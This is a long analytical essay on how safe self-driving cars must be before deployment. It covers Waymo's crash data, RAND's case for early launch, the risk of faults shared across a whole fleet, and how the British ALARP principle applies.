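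Newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re, that compared Waymo's cars with human-driven ones from model years 2018 to 2021. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims. Waymo collaborated on the study, so it is less independent than the institute's.

The institute's study has weaknesses too. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and on crash descriptions that companies had partly redacted. Their San Francisco baseline includes Oakland and other nearby areas where Waymo didn't drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of crashes involving human drivers in the baseline, which suggests that Waymo's cars kept to slower streets. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody publishes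 human mileage by speed limit.

### Deaths, and other companies

None of this establishes that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in crashes involving automated vehicles in their study period, but the human drivers in their comparison were involved in only about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would average about one fatal crash, and would have none about a third of the time.

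Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. A rough estimate from its other figures is about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where the human benchmark predicts 58, so it's unlikely that more than 3 were fatal. Human drivers at the institute's rate would have had about 6 fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have 3 or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

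Fatal crashes are so few that one unusual case can change the result. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one from January 2025. A person driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killing someone in one of them. The victim's car then bumped an empty Waymo. According to Miller, this crash makes up a third of a New York report's statistical case that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's professional ride-hail drivers. The Waymo was not at fault, but an analyst who leaves the crash out for that reason must also remove blameless stopped cars from the human figures.

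Waymo also has indirect evidence about deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the company's simulator predicts what people and cars would have done.

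No other American operator has published enough data for a similar comparison. Teoh and colleagues report that the rest release little or no mileage, and no federal rule requires them to. They found 41 police-reportable crashes involving the driverless cars of Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate without the mileage. They want regulators to require monthly mileage reports by location. A regulator can't use Waymo's record as evidence for a competitor whose cars have different sensors and software.

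### From past miles to future ones

Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated and expects it to take years to learn the net effect on safety at scale. The institute's findings make it hard to argue that the claims are overstated for injuries on city streets. His point about scale is stronger, because the 275-million-mile formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but companies keep changing their software and the places they serve.

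Earlier miles are weaker evidence about a new version of the software, which may drive differently. Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, that most of its miles are recent, and that it tests every release before use. The second point is correct, since its cars drove about four fifths of those miles after 2024. But suppose a new release has driven 20 million miles. At the old rate, it would have had about 13 injury crashes, so a doubling would probably be noticeable. It would have had only 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death. If the new release made those crashes five times as common, we would still expect only about one, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck.

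A safety record also may not carry over to new places. Waymo's results hold up across five metropolitan areas, which is some reason to expect similar results in similar cities. But none of the five has much snow, and the figures leave out freeways, where people do about a quarter of their driving. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* reports that Waymo got clearance to drive on freeways around three of its cities only in November 2025. Its good record on city streets was therefore little evidence of how its cars would handle the freeway construction closures that led to California's ban.

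As a fleet grows, it encounters rarer situations. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects a new batch of problems with every tenfold increase in fleet size. His examples at 100 cars include wet concrete and utility poles in the middle of the street. A fleet that has driven 50 million miles has probably never encountered a situation that arises once in 100 million miles, while a fleet that drives a billion miles a year encounters it about ten times a year.

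Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better because they leave fewer people to hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymos in the institute's sample, 31 were empty. Fifteen of the 33 occupied cars were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the empty ones. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers, with possible injuries counted for both, would then fall from 75 to 66 per cent. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82 per cent.

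Empty trips also add traffic, which a crash rate per mile doesn't show. If a taxi drives one mile empty for every mile with a passenger, its crash rate per passenger-carrying mile is double its rate per mile driven. At Waymo's current rates, the extra driving could not plausibly cancel the safety benefit. Its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced.

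Robotaxi crash figures measure cars and remote staff working together while a phone network was available. Waymo says its staff give a car extra information when it meets something confusing, and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry best practice. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that such workers are drivers in a practical sense. Gizmodo found that companies disclose little about how often staff intervene, so if a company doubled its fleet without hiring more staff, outsiders could not tell whether the old figures still applied.

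Crash figures leave out some harm. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police data on human drivers work the same way. If a Waymo taxi stops without warning and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the taxi has no crash on its record. Blocking a fire engine isn't recorded as a crash either, though Koopman counts it among the industry's safety problems. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours automated vehicles if they stop in odd places more often than people do.

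### A fault that every car shares

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but a fleet of automated vehicles runs the same software, so a fault in one car is usually a fault in all of them. According to *Robotaxi Open Letter*, a campaign document, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles in 2025 because their software had led to collisions with road barriers.

Shared faults undermine the statistics because the formulas assume that crashes are independent. As a deliberately extreme example, suppose that machines do all the driving in the region where human drivers kill 100 people a year. They kill 10 in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an update with a fault that kills 1,000 more before anyone can stop the cars. The expected toll is 10 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 110 a year, so the fleet fails the net-benefit threshold. Yet it has a 35 per cent chance of going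 ten years without such a fault, and its record would then show 90 per cent fewer deaths than human driving over an enormous number of miles.

The risk comes with each update, so more miles on the same software would not reveal it. The formula for a record without failures still works if n counts updates and F is the chance that an update introduces a disastrous fault. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this chance is below 1 in 100, a company would need about 300 updates in a row without a disaster. Even then, the result would apply to the next update only if the company prepared it as carefully as the others.

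Companies can limit the damage by installing each update on a few cars first and by keeping the ability to stop the whole fleet quickly. Because the cars run the same software, engineers who find a fault can also correct it in every car within days, which nobody can do with human drivers. But a trial on a few cars catches only frequent faults. A fault that appears once in 50 million miles would probably go undetected in a trial of 5 million miles and reach the whole fleet.

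## RAND's case for deploying early

Human drivers continue to kill people while a company gathers evidence about its automated cars. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many deaths could result from waiting for proof. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing automated vehicles on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. It concludes that waiting could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths in the United States.

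### How the model works

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents the model behind that conclusion. Users enter their own assumptions, including how quickly automated vehicles will spread and improve, and the model calculates how many people would die each year with and without them. The inputs for the world without automated vehicles are the growth in driving and the change in the safety of ordinary cars. The other inputs are when and how widely automated vehicles spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at launch and afterwards, and whether those already sold can receive improvements.

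In simplified form, let V be the miles Americans would drive in some year without automated vehicles, and h the human death rate per mile. Deaths would then be Vh. With automated vehicles, people still drive U miles themselves, and the machines drive A miles at a death rate of m, so

deaths = Uh + Am.

If automation leaves total travel unchanged, then U + A = V, and the number of lives saved that year is A(h − m). This equals the machines' share of all miles, times the fraction by which they are safer than human drivers, times the deaths that would otherwise occur. If the machines drive 40 per cent of the miles, are 90 per cent safer, and 50,000 people would otherwise die, they save 18,000 lives.

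The less obvious inputs can change this a great deal. Suppose cars sold when the technology was 10 per cent safer drive half the automated miles, and cars sold when it was 90 per cent safer drive the rest. The whole fleet is 90 per cent safer if software updates reach the old cars, but averages only 50 per cent safer if they don't. Extra travel can also cancel a small improvement, because a car that is 10 per cent safer per mile saves no lives if its owner travels 11 per cent further. The US National Academies think personal automated vehicles could increase total driving. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* notes that ordinary cars are improving too. A car only 10 per cent safer than the drivers of 2017 could therefore in time become more dangerous than the drivers around it.

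### Comparing the three thresholds

Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes their main results. In the short term, launching at 10 per cent saved more lives than waiting for 75 or 90 per cent in nearly all the conditions they explored, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives in all of them, in many cases over half a million more.

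Early launch did better than waiting in every long-term scenario. Waiting came closest where the vehicles improved quickly without widespread use, which RAND considers implausible. Early launch still isn't certain to do better in reality, because the scenarios cover only the range of inputs the researchers chose. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Mozes (2017), *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, partly because there was no agreed way to compare the vehicles with human drivers.

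Kalra also had a family tie to the industry. Her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle start-up, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) discloses this and states that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which RAND funded from gifts and its own income. Anyone can rerun the arithmetic, so a bias would more likely affect the judgement that fast improvement without wide use is implausible, on which the comparison depends heavily.

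### Launching in 2020 or 2040

The same article illustrates the argument with two scenarios. In the first, consumers can buy automated vehicles from 2020, when the vehicles are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. They become 90 per cent safer by 2035, take 40 years to account for 80 per cent of miles driven in America, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulations keep the vehicles off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers are keener, so the vehicles account for 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

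A simple version of the model comes close to both totals. It assumes that the vehicles' share of miles and their safety each rise in a straight line, that the share stays at 80 per cent once it gets there, that updates reach every car, and that total travel doesn't change. By 2070 the early launch prevents the equivalent of 21 years of road deaths, and the late launch prevents 10.8 years' worth. At 53,000 deaths a year without automation, that is 1.11 million and 570,000 lives. The 53,000 was chosen to fit RAND's totals. More than 37,000 people died in 2016, and RAND's scenarios assume that travel, and deaths with it, will grow. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones affect the results most.

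| Assumptions in the simplified model | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2020, as in RAND's first scenario | 1.11 million |
| The same, but improvement to 90% takes 40 years | 920,000 |
| The same, but the cars never get beyond 10% safer | 130,000 |
| Launch in 2040, as in RAND's second scenario | 570,000 |
| The same, but the cars take 40 years to spread | 430,000 |
| Launch nearly perfect cars in 2025, spreading in 30 years | 1.14 million |

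Most of the gap arises because the vehicles spread sooner after an early launch. By 2040 the early launch has saved about 160,000 people, less than a third of its eventual lead. After that the cars are equally safe in both scenarios, but the early fleet already drives 40 per cent of all miles, while the late one starts from zero. Growth in driving affects the totals much more than it affects which launch saves more lives. If deaths stayed at their 2024 level of about 39,000 a year, the early launch would save roughly 830,000 people and the late one 425,000.

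Launching early saves more lives only if the cars keep improving and the wait for better ones is long. If the cars stopped improving before they were about 46 per cent safer than human drivers, waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect ones would save more people. If nearly perfect cars arrived within about six years, they would save as many people by 2070 as the cars launched in 2020, because RAND assumes that people would adopt them faster.

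These figures support launching early only if wide use improves the cars faster than testing would, regulators can tell that a car is safer before it goes on sale, and a fatal crash does not provoke a backlash that halts adoption. The argument also treats a death in 2022 and a death in 2062 as equally bad.

### Learning from use

According to RAND's article, the cars' software depends largely on experience of different roads and situations, so more miles should bring faster improvement. Groves told Mozes that nearly perfect vehicles might be extremely difficult to achieve "without widespread deployment". The claim is plausible, but the amount of deployment needed depends on how quickly the benefit of additional miles diminishes.

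*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) models failure rates with a power-law learning curve, in which every doubling of miles cuts the rate by the same proportion. To go from 10 to 90 per cent safer than human drivers, autonomous vehicles would have to cut their death rate to a ninth of its starting level. That takes about 70 times the original mileage if each doubling cuts the rate by 30 per cent, and nearly 2 million times if each doubling cuts it by only 10 per cent. A company that started with a million test miles could drive the 70 million miles needed in the faster case with a pilot fleet, but the slower case would require almost 2 trillion miles, which only mass use could provide.

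Waymo's record looks more like the first case. Its cars had about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the 50 million miles they drove up to 2024, which is 0.0015 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. At least for injuries on city streets in mild climates, the cars seem to have improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. They haven't done so for every kind of driving. Groves expected that the cars might take a very long time to become many times better than people in all conditions, but thought they could still bring large benefits in some.

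The later miles are harder to interpret. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) puts Waymo's reduction in injury crashes at 82 per cent after 220 million miles, and it was still 82 per cent after 271 million. The cars may have stopped improving much, or the company may have used the improvement to expand into harder places. Recent progress would also be hard to see in cumulative figures.

Engineers proposed airbags in the 1950s, and General Motors first sold them in the early 1970s, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo. Early designs endangered some occupants, and makers used crash data to correct them. One estimate attributes 320 deaths to airbags by the start of 2009, compared with about 50,000 lives saved by 2017. This history supports learning from use, even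 about a flaw that killed people. But Scanlon and colleagues also write that fundamental improvements to a safety technology tend to slow down after its release, which is a problem for a policy that relies on most of the improvement coming later.

Where test cars drive matters as well as how far. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) simulated a method that chose test routes based on what earlier trips had revealed. The method stopped after 100 rounds of deployment, compared with 564 when routes were chosen at random, and exposed the public to less risk. A developer may therefore learn more from a small, well-placed fleet than from a much larger one that drives wherever its customers live.

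### Knowing when a car is 10 per cent safer

Kalra admitted to Transport Topics that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate that a car had reached a given level of safety. The problem is worst at the threshold her report favours, a 10 per cent reduction in deaths. Confirming that reduction takes 51 billion miles of driving, by the same formula that gives 11 billion for a 20 per cent reduction. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and at that pace would need some 255 years. Confirming a 10 per cent reduction in reported injuries would take about 720 million miles, but it would not show that deaths had also fallen.

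An 80 per cent reduction in deaths would be detectable after about 580 million miles of driving. A regulator therefore has some hope of checking whether cars meet a stricter threshold, an advantage the RAND model leaves out. A regulator who approves cars believed to be 10 per cent safer than human drivers will sometimes approve cars that are worse. If the cars were really 20 per cent worse and drove 5 per cent of American miles, they would kill about 370 more people a year than the drivers they replaced, at 2016 levels.

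Optimism about the starting point often relies on how many crashes people cause. RAND's article attributes more than 90 per cent of crashes to human error. Koopman (2023) told Congress that the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board had refuted a similar figure, 94 per cent, and that computer drivers would also make mistakes. Brookings reports that in 2024 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, warned policymakers not to assume that full automation would necessarily reduce deaths. RAND's model also leaves out hacking, which could make many cars dangerous at once.

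### The risk of a backlash

Groves warned that if early deaths shocked an unprepared public, "the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years". The simplified model allows a rough estimate of the effect. If the cars launch in 2020, a crash halts their use in 2025, and nearly perfect cars return in 2045 and spread over 30 years, the early launch saves 400,000 people by 2070 instead of 1.11 million. Launching early would still save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of such a halt was above about three in four.

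Launching early has less of an advantage over a short wait. If self-driving cars launched in 2025 at 50 per cent safer than human drivers, became 90 per cent safer by 2035, and drove 80 per cent of miles by 2060, they would save 1.04 million people, only about 70,000 fewer than the 2020 launch. If five more years of work removed the danger of a backlash, the delay would be worthwhile whenever the earlier launch carried more than a one-in-ten chance of a 20-year halt.

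Kalra told a RAND writer that a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right answer probably lies between launching cars that are just better than average and waiting for near-perfection. The report also ends by suggesting that a middle ground may save the most lives. Koopman and Widen say it popularised the idea that a 10 per cent improvement should dictate deployment, and many people have read it that way, but it never recommends ignoring public reaction.

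Events since then suggest that a single crash is unlikely to stop every company. A test vehicle killed someone in 2018, and the industry carried on. Cruise ended its driverless service in 2023 after a high-profile incident. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) links that incident and others to the wider debate about safety. Waymo kept expanding, and when California restricted its cars in November 2026, the state closed only the freeways to them. These events don't show how the public would react to a shared software fault that killed dozens of people in a day.

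Pressure for a halt can also come from people worried about jobs. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* reports that Senator Josh Hawley and labour organisations want to ban self-driving cars for this reason. Making the cars safer wouldn't address that concern, and might strengthen it if safer cars spread faster.

### Present risk for future benefit

Koopman and Widen object that early deployment can transfer risk from future road users to present ones, who face more danger so that the lessons from their crashes will protect others later. They call the decision to make this transfer ethically controversial, and ask how much to discount the future benefit, since it is delayed and may never come.

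This objection mostly doesn't apply to launching cars that are 10 per cent better than human drivers, if the estimate of safety is right. Total deaths fall from the first year, although some groups may still fare worse, like the children at stopped school buses described earlier. But nothing in RAND's reasoning requires the cars to be 10 per cent better at launch. Suppose the cars of 2020 had been 20 per cent *worse* than people and had still become 90 per cent better by 2035. In the simplified model, they would kill about 260 more people than human drivers in their first three years. They would then save 1.10 million by 2070, almost as many as cars that started out safer, and over 500,000 more than a launch in 2040. Someone who cares only about the long-run total should support that launch, even though the cars fail the net-benefit threshold on the day of release.

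Discounting lives saved by 3 per cent for each year of delay increases the advantage of launching in 2020 over 2040 from a factor of 1.9 to about 2.4, because the early launch saves people sooner. Doubt about whether the cars will improve is a stronger objection, since cars that stay worse than human drivers would keep doing harm until someone withdrew them. Even so, if only the expected number of lives matters, a fairly small chance that the cars improve would outweigh 260 deaths.

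So the objection has to rest on what a company may do to people without their agreement. Kalra's reply, in effect, is that society already imposes this kind of risk by licensing new drivers at a fairly low standard, because they need to drive to become good at it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the benefits are distributed differently. Nearly everyone whom new drivers endanger has been or will be a new driver, so the risk and the benefit roughly even out over a lifetime. A pedestrian killed by an immature automated vehicle in 2021 gets nothing from the safer cars of 2060, while the company that learned from the death may earn a great deal from them.

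### Small fleets instead of a consumer launch

The consumer launch of 2020 never happened. Driverless vehicles have come almost entirely as commercial fleets, as Scanlon and colleagues point out. The baseline in *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) puts market entry at 2035 for cars that drive themselves under stated conditions and at 2040 for cars that do so everywhere. Europe may therefore get private self-driving cars close to the date of RAND's late launch, without any rule that demanded near-perfection. Sceptics had expected slow progress, and VTPI, a Canadian transport institute, noted that most optimistic forecasts came from people with a financial interest in the industry.

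Waymo has added cities in stages, sometimes several at once. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) says the company admitted riders gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa after tens of thousands had signed up. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 500 in Phoenix and a few dozen in Denver. According to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027.

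This kind of launch changes several of RAND's inputs. The company owns its cars, so it can update or ground all of them, whereas a private owner might keep an old car for 15 years. Regulators can close a road type or a city without ending the service. But extra driving is a bigger problem. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo's cars are safer per mile by enough to offset the empty miles, but a competitor with the same share of empty miles, whose cars were only 10 per cent safer per mile, would cause about 70 per cent more deaths than the private cars it replaced.

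The largest difference is scale. Waymo's cars cover about 200 million miles a year, or 0.006 per cent of the 3.3 trillion that Americans drive. At the national death rate, human drivers would kill two or three people over that distance, so even a fleet that never killed anyone would save only that many lives a year. With 20,000 cars, it would save about 12.

A pause now would lead to almost no additional deaths if the company could catch up afterwards. But if a year's pause delays the whole later spread of the vehicles by a year, the total number of people saved by 2070 falls by the number saved in the final year, which is 38,000 in the simplified model. The date of the first passenger ride therefore matters much less than how fast use of the vehicles grows afterwards, and RAND's comparison of launch dates combines the two.

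### Later models of timing

Freedman, Kim and Muennig (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, estimated the cost of each additional year of healthy life that autonomous vehicles would bring. For private cars, it was about $1.4 million at the time and would fall to about $174,000 in five years. Autonomous taxis were already cheaper than taxis with human drivers, and potentially safer. In their model, the cost of expensive sensors is spread over a taxi's many trips, so the best launch date depends on how the vehicle is used as well as how safe it is.

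Economists have since treated learning as something a regulator can influence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from expanding a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Expansion may spread a dangerous technology irreversibly, while waiting delays its benefits. The regulator in the model faces a better-informed firm that doesn't bear all the harm it may cause, or that gains more than its share if things go well.

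They prove that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. To set the cap, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm may expand more slowly than the cap allows. Because the firm is keener to expand than the public would be, holding back probably means it has worrying information, so the public gains from its caution. If the number of possible scales is finite, this is also the only such policy that the regulator will always have reason to keep to. The result applies only partly to robotaxis, because the model assumes that nobody can reverse an expansion, while a regulator can ground a fleet. However, deaths are irreversible, and a city's reliance on the service is also irreversible to some extent.

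*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a related question, when to pause AI development for a fixed period of extra safety research. It finds that an early pause is best if research stays equally productive and its results keep their value. A later pause is better only when stronger models would make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. The parallel with cars is that a developer should postpone safety work only if the later work would be better by enough to make up for the harm in the meantime.

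In June 2026 the American group Families for Safe Streets, founded by people bereaved or injured in crashes, published *Safety First, Always*, a framework for deploying self-driving cars in five stages, from simulation to full commercial use. Regulators decide when a company may advance. Before full deployment, its vehicles must average no more than a tenth of the human rate of deaths, injuries and crashes, and must be at least as safe as human drivers in every set of operating conditions. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the framework, argues that the stages answer RAND's objection to strict thresholds, because cars two or four times safer than human drivers could already carry passengers in supervised pilots, where they would save some lives and keep learning.

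The same review suggests that Waymo already meets the tenfold standard, which is true for serious injuries, where the reduction is 94 or 95 per cent. But injury crashes are down by 82 per cent, which makes its cars only five or six times safer by that measure, and nobody can yet measure their effect on deaths. Applied strictly, the rule would keep the safest known fleet in the pilot stages. Whether many more people would die as a result depends on how large a pilot may grow, which the published summary of the framework doesn't specify.

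## ALARP, GAMAB and MEM

Engineers in mining, nuclear power and railways had to decide how safe was safe enough long before RAND chose its 10 per cent improvement or Families for Safe Streets chose its tenfold margin. Developers of automated vehicles now borrow three of those engineers' principles. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is a British duty to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") comes from French railways and compares a new system with an existing one. MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") comes from Germany and caps the risk of death that one new system may add.

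HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the British transport department, proposed that makers of low-speed automated vehicles could choose to argue for the vehicles' safety using ALARP, GAMAB or positive risk balance. It advised against a single numerical limit for every vehicle. But the principles can give different answers, and the earlier example of cars that drive past stopped school buses shows that the answer can depend heavily on whose risk one measures.

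### A death in a coal mine

ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground road gave way. An Act of 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. According to a case summary by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr (2017), an owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had to decide what those words meant.

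The court held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". An owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and was excused from acting only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner has to do this weighing before the accident, as Bampton (2025) notes in a talk on ALARP, so a maker that knows its cars drive past school buses can't wait for the first death to work out whether a fix is worth the money.

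The phrase now runs through British safety law. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, contrasts the duty with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In an ordinary analysis, one adopts a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, one adopts it unless the costs are grossly disproportionate. Let C be the yearly cost of a safety measure, n the number of deaths it prevents each year, v the money value of preventing one death, and k the factor at which disproportion becomes gross. The measure is compulsory unless

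C > k × n × v.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the same test with k equal to 1.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE's main policy statement, also limits what may go into C. The duty-holder has to subtract savings, such as less damage to its property, and can't include the price of a "deluxe" measure where a standard one would do. Its ability to pay is irrelevant, so a struggling start-up has the same duty as Alphabet.

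### The bands of risk

ALARP operates within limits that HSE first set out for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield's report on a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell recommended a public account of how regulators judge nuclear risks, and HSE published the first version in February 1988. The 2001 document extended the scheme to other hazards. It divides risks into three bands by a person's annual chance of being killed.

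| Band | Members of the public | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, whatever the benefits | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in farming and forestry, among the most dangerous British industries, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in an accident in 1999–2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Consultants complain about how companies use the bands, for example in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues. One mistake is to treat the lowest band as an exemption. HSE would not usually press for further measures there, but companies must still take any that are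 reasonably practicable.

In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is within the lowest band. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were putting tenants at risk by skipping simple appliance safety checks to save money. HSE expected landlords to remove a danger they could fix cheaply, even though the average risk was low. This is close to the reasoning behind the deontic design standard.

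HSE also assesses accidents that kill many people separately. For major industrial sites, it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The fleet in the earlier example has a 10 per cent chance each year of an update that kills 1,000 people, which is 500 times that limit. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of hazard, but a fault shared by every car in a region is more like an explosion at a chemical plant than like ordinary road crashes.

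HSE has been reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors, though HSE (2025) has no intention of changing the principles behind the bands.

### What the school-bus fix is worth

In the school-bus example, the known flaw kills 15 of the region's 500,000 bus-riding children each year, or 30 in a million. Other crashes bring each child's yearly risk to 34.5 in a million, about a third of the upper limit for the public. Everyone else's risk is 4.5 in a million. Both groups fall in the tolerable band, so these risk levels alone don't rule out the launch, but the maker has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

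That requires a value for v. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure from the appraisal of road schemes. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one death on average. The school-bus fix reduces each child's risk by 3 in 100,000, so it is worth £30 a year per child, or £15 million a year in total.

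The value of k is much less certain. HSE's cost-benefit guidance has no formula for it, and the courts have never said what makes a disproportion gross. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public they use 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. The maker in the example would therefore have to pay for the fix unless it cost more than £30 million a year at a factor of 2, or £150 million at a factor of 10.

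A software fix is mostly a one-off expense, so the maker would compare its cost with several years of benefits. HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of about 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, ten years of benefits from the fix are worth about £138 million, and even a factor of 2 would oblige the maker to spend up to £277 million. Correcting a car's response to school buses is very unlikely to cost that much.

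The choice of v can matter more than the choice of k. Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Risk Assessment*, put common values of a prevented death between $1 million and $15 million, a 15-fold range, compared with a fivefold range for HSE's factors of 2 to 10. The Norwegian offshore industry has used values as high as 500 million kroner in extreme cases.

In any case, the maker might not be allowed to rely on this arithmetic. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to fall below it. Human drivers in the United States have a legal duty to stop for a school bus. An inspector who regarded this as good practice for machines too would require the fix regardless of cost.

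Economists object to gross disproportion because it can waste money. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* points out that some regulators require measures that cost-benefit analysis rejects because their costs exceed their benefits. If the maker spent £150 million a year to prevent 15 deaths, the same money could prevent 150 deaths in road schemes that cost £1 million for each death prevented. HSE answers that a regulator judging one company can't send that company's money elsewhere. When HSE considers an investment in railway safety, it does not ask whether the health service could use the money better, which is a question for the government. It also wants a bias towards safety because estimates of risk are uncertain. Those are good reasons for some bias, but they don't explain why it should be tenfold.

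### Whether lives lost to delay count

Waiting six months for the fix instead of launching at once saves 5 children but leads to 25 other deaths on the roads. What ALARP requires depends heavily on whether those 25 deaths are counted.

HSE discusses a similar case in which a railway company raises its fares and may push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. HSE doesn't expect the company to count the resulting deaths, because the company can't control how people choose to travel or estimate the overall effect. But HSE says it would be "quite proper" for the government to consider them.

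If the car maker applied that rule strictly, it would count the 30 deaths its cars would cause in six months and none of the 50 that would happen if it waited. The safest course would then be never to sell the cars. HSE's reason for excusing the railway is also weaker here, because the whole case for automated vehicles is that they replace human drivers, and the maker has studied how much safer they are. But the maker has an interest in exaggerating that benefit, so a regulator should make the estimate.

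A regulator that includes the 25 lives still has to decide how to count them. If they are part of the sacrifice, the sacrifice is five times the benefit. Waiting would then be grossly disproportionate under a factor of 3 but compulsory under a factor of 10. The second result is hard to defend, because favouring safety ten to one makes sense when weighing it against money, but when weighing it against other lives, the same bias could require up to ten deaths to prevent one.

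It is better to subtract the lives lost from the lives saved before comparing the result with money. Waiting then loses 20 more lives than it saves, and ALARP can't require a measure that makes people less safe overall. When HSE writes regulations, it similarly examines whether a measure against one risk would increase another, as when a ban on one solvent leads factories to use a more dangerous one.

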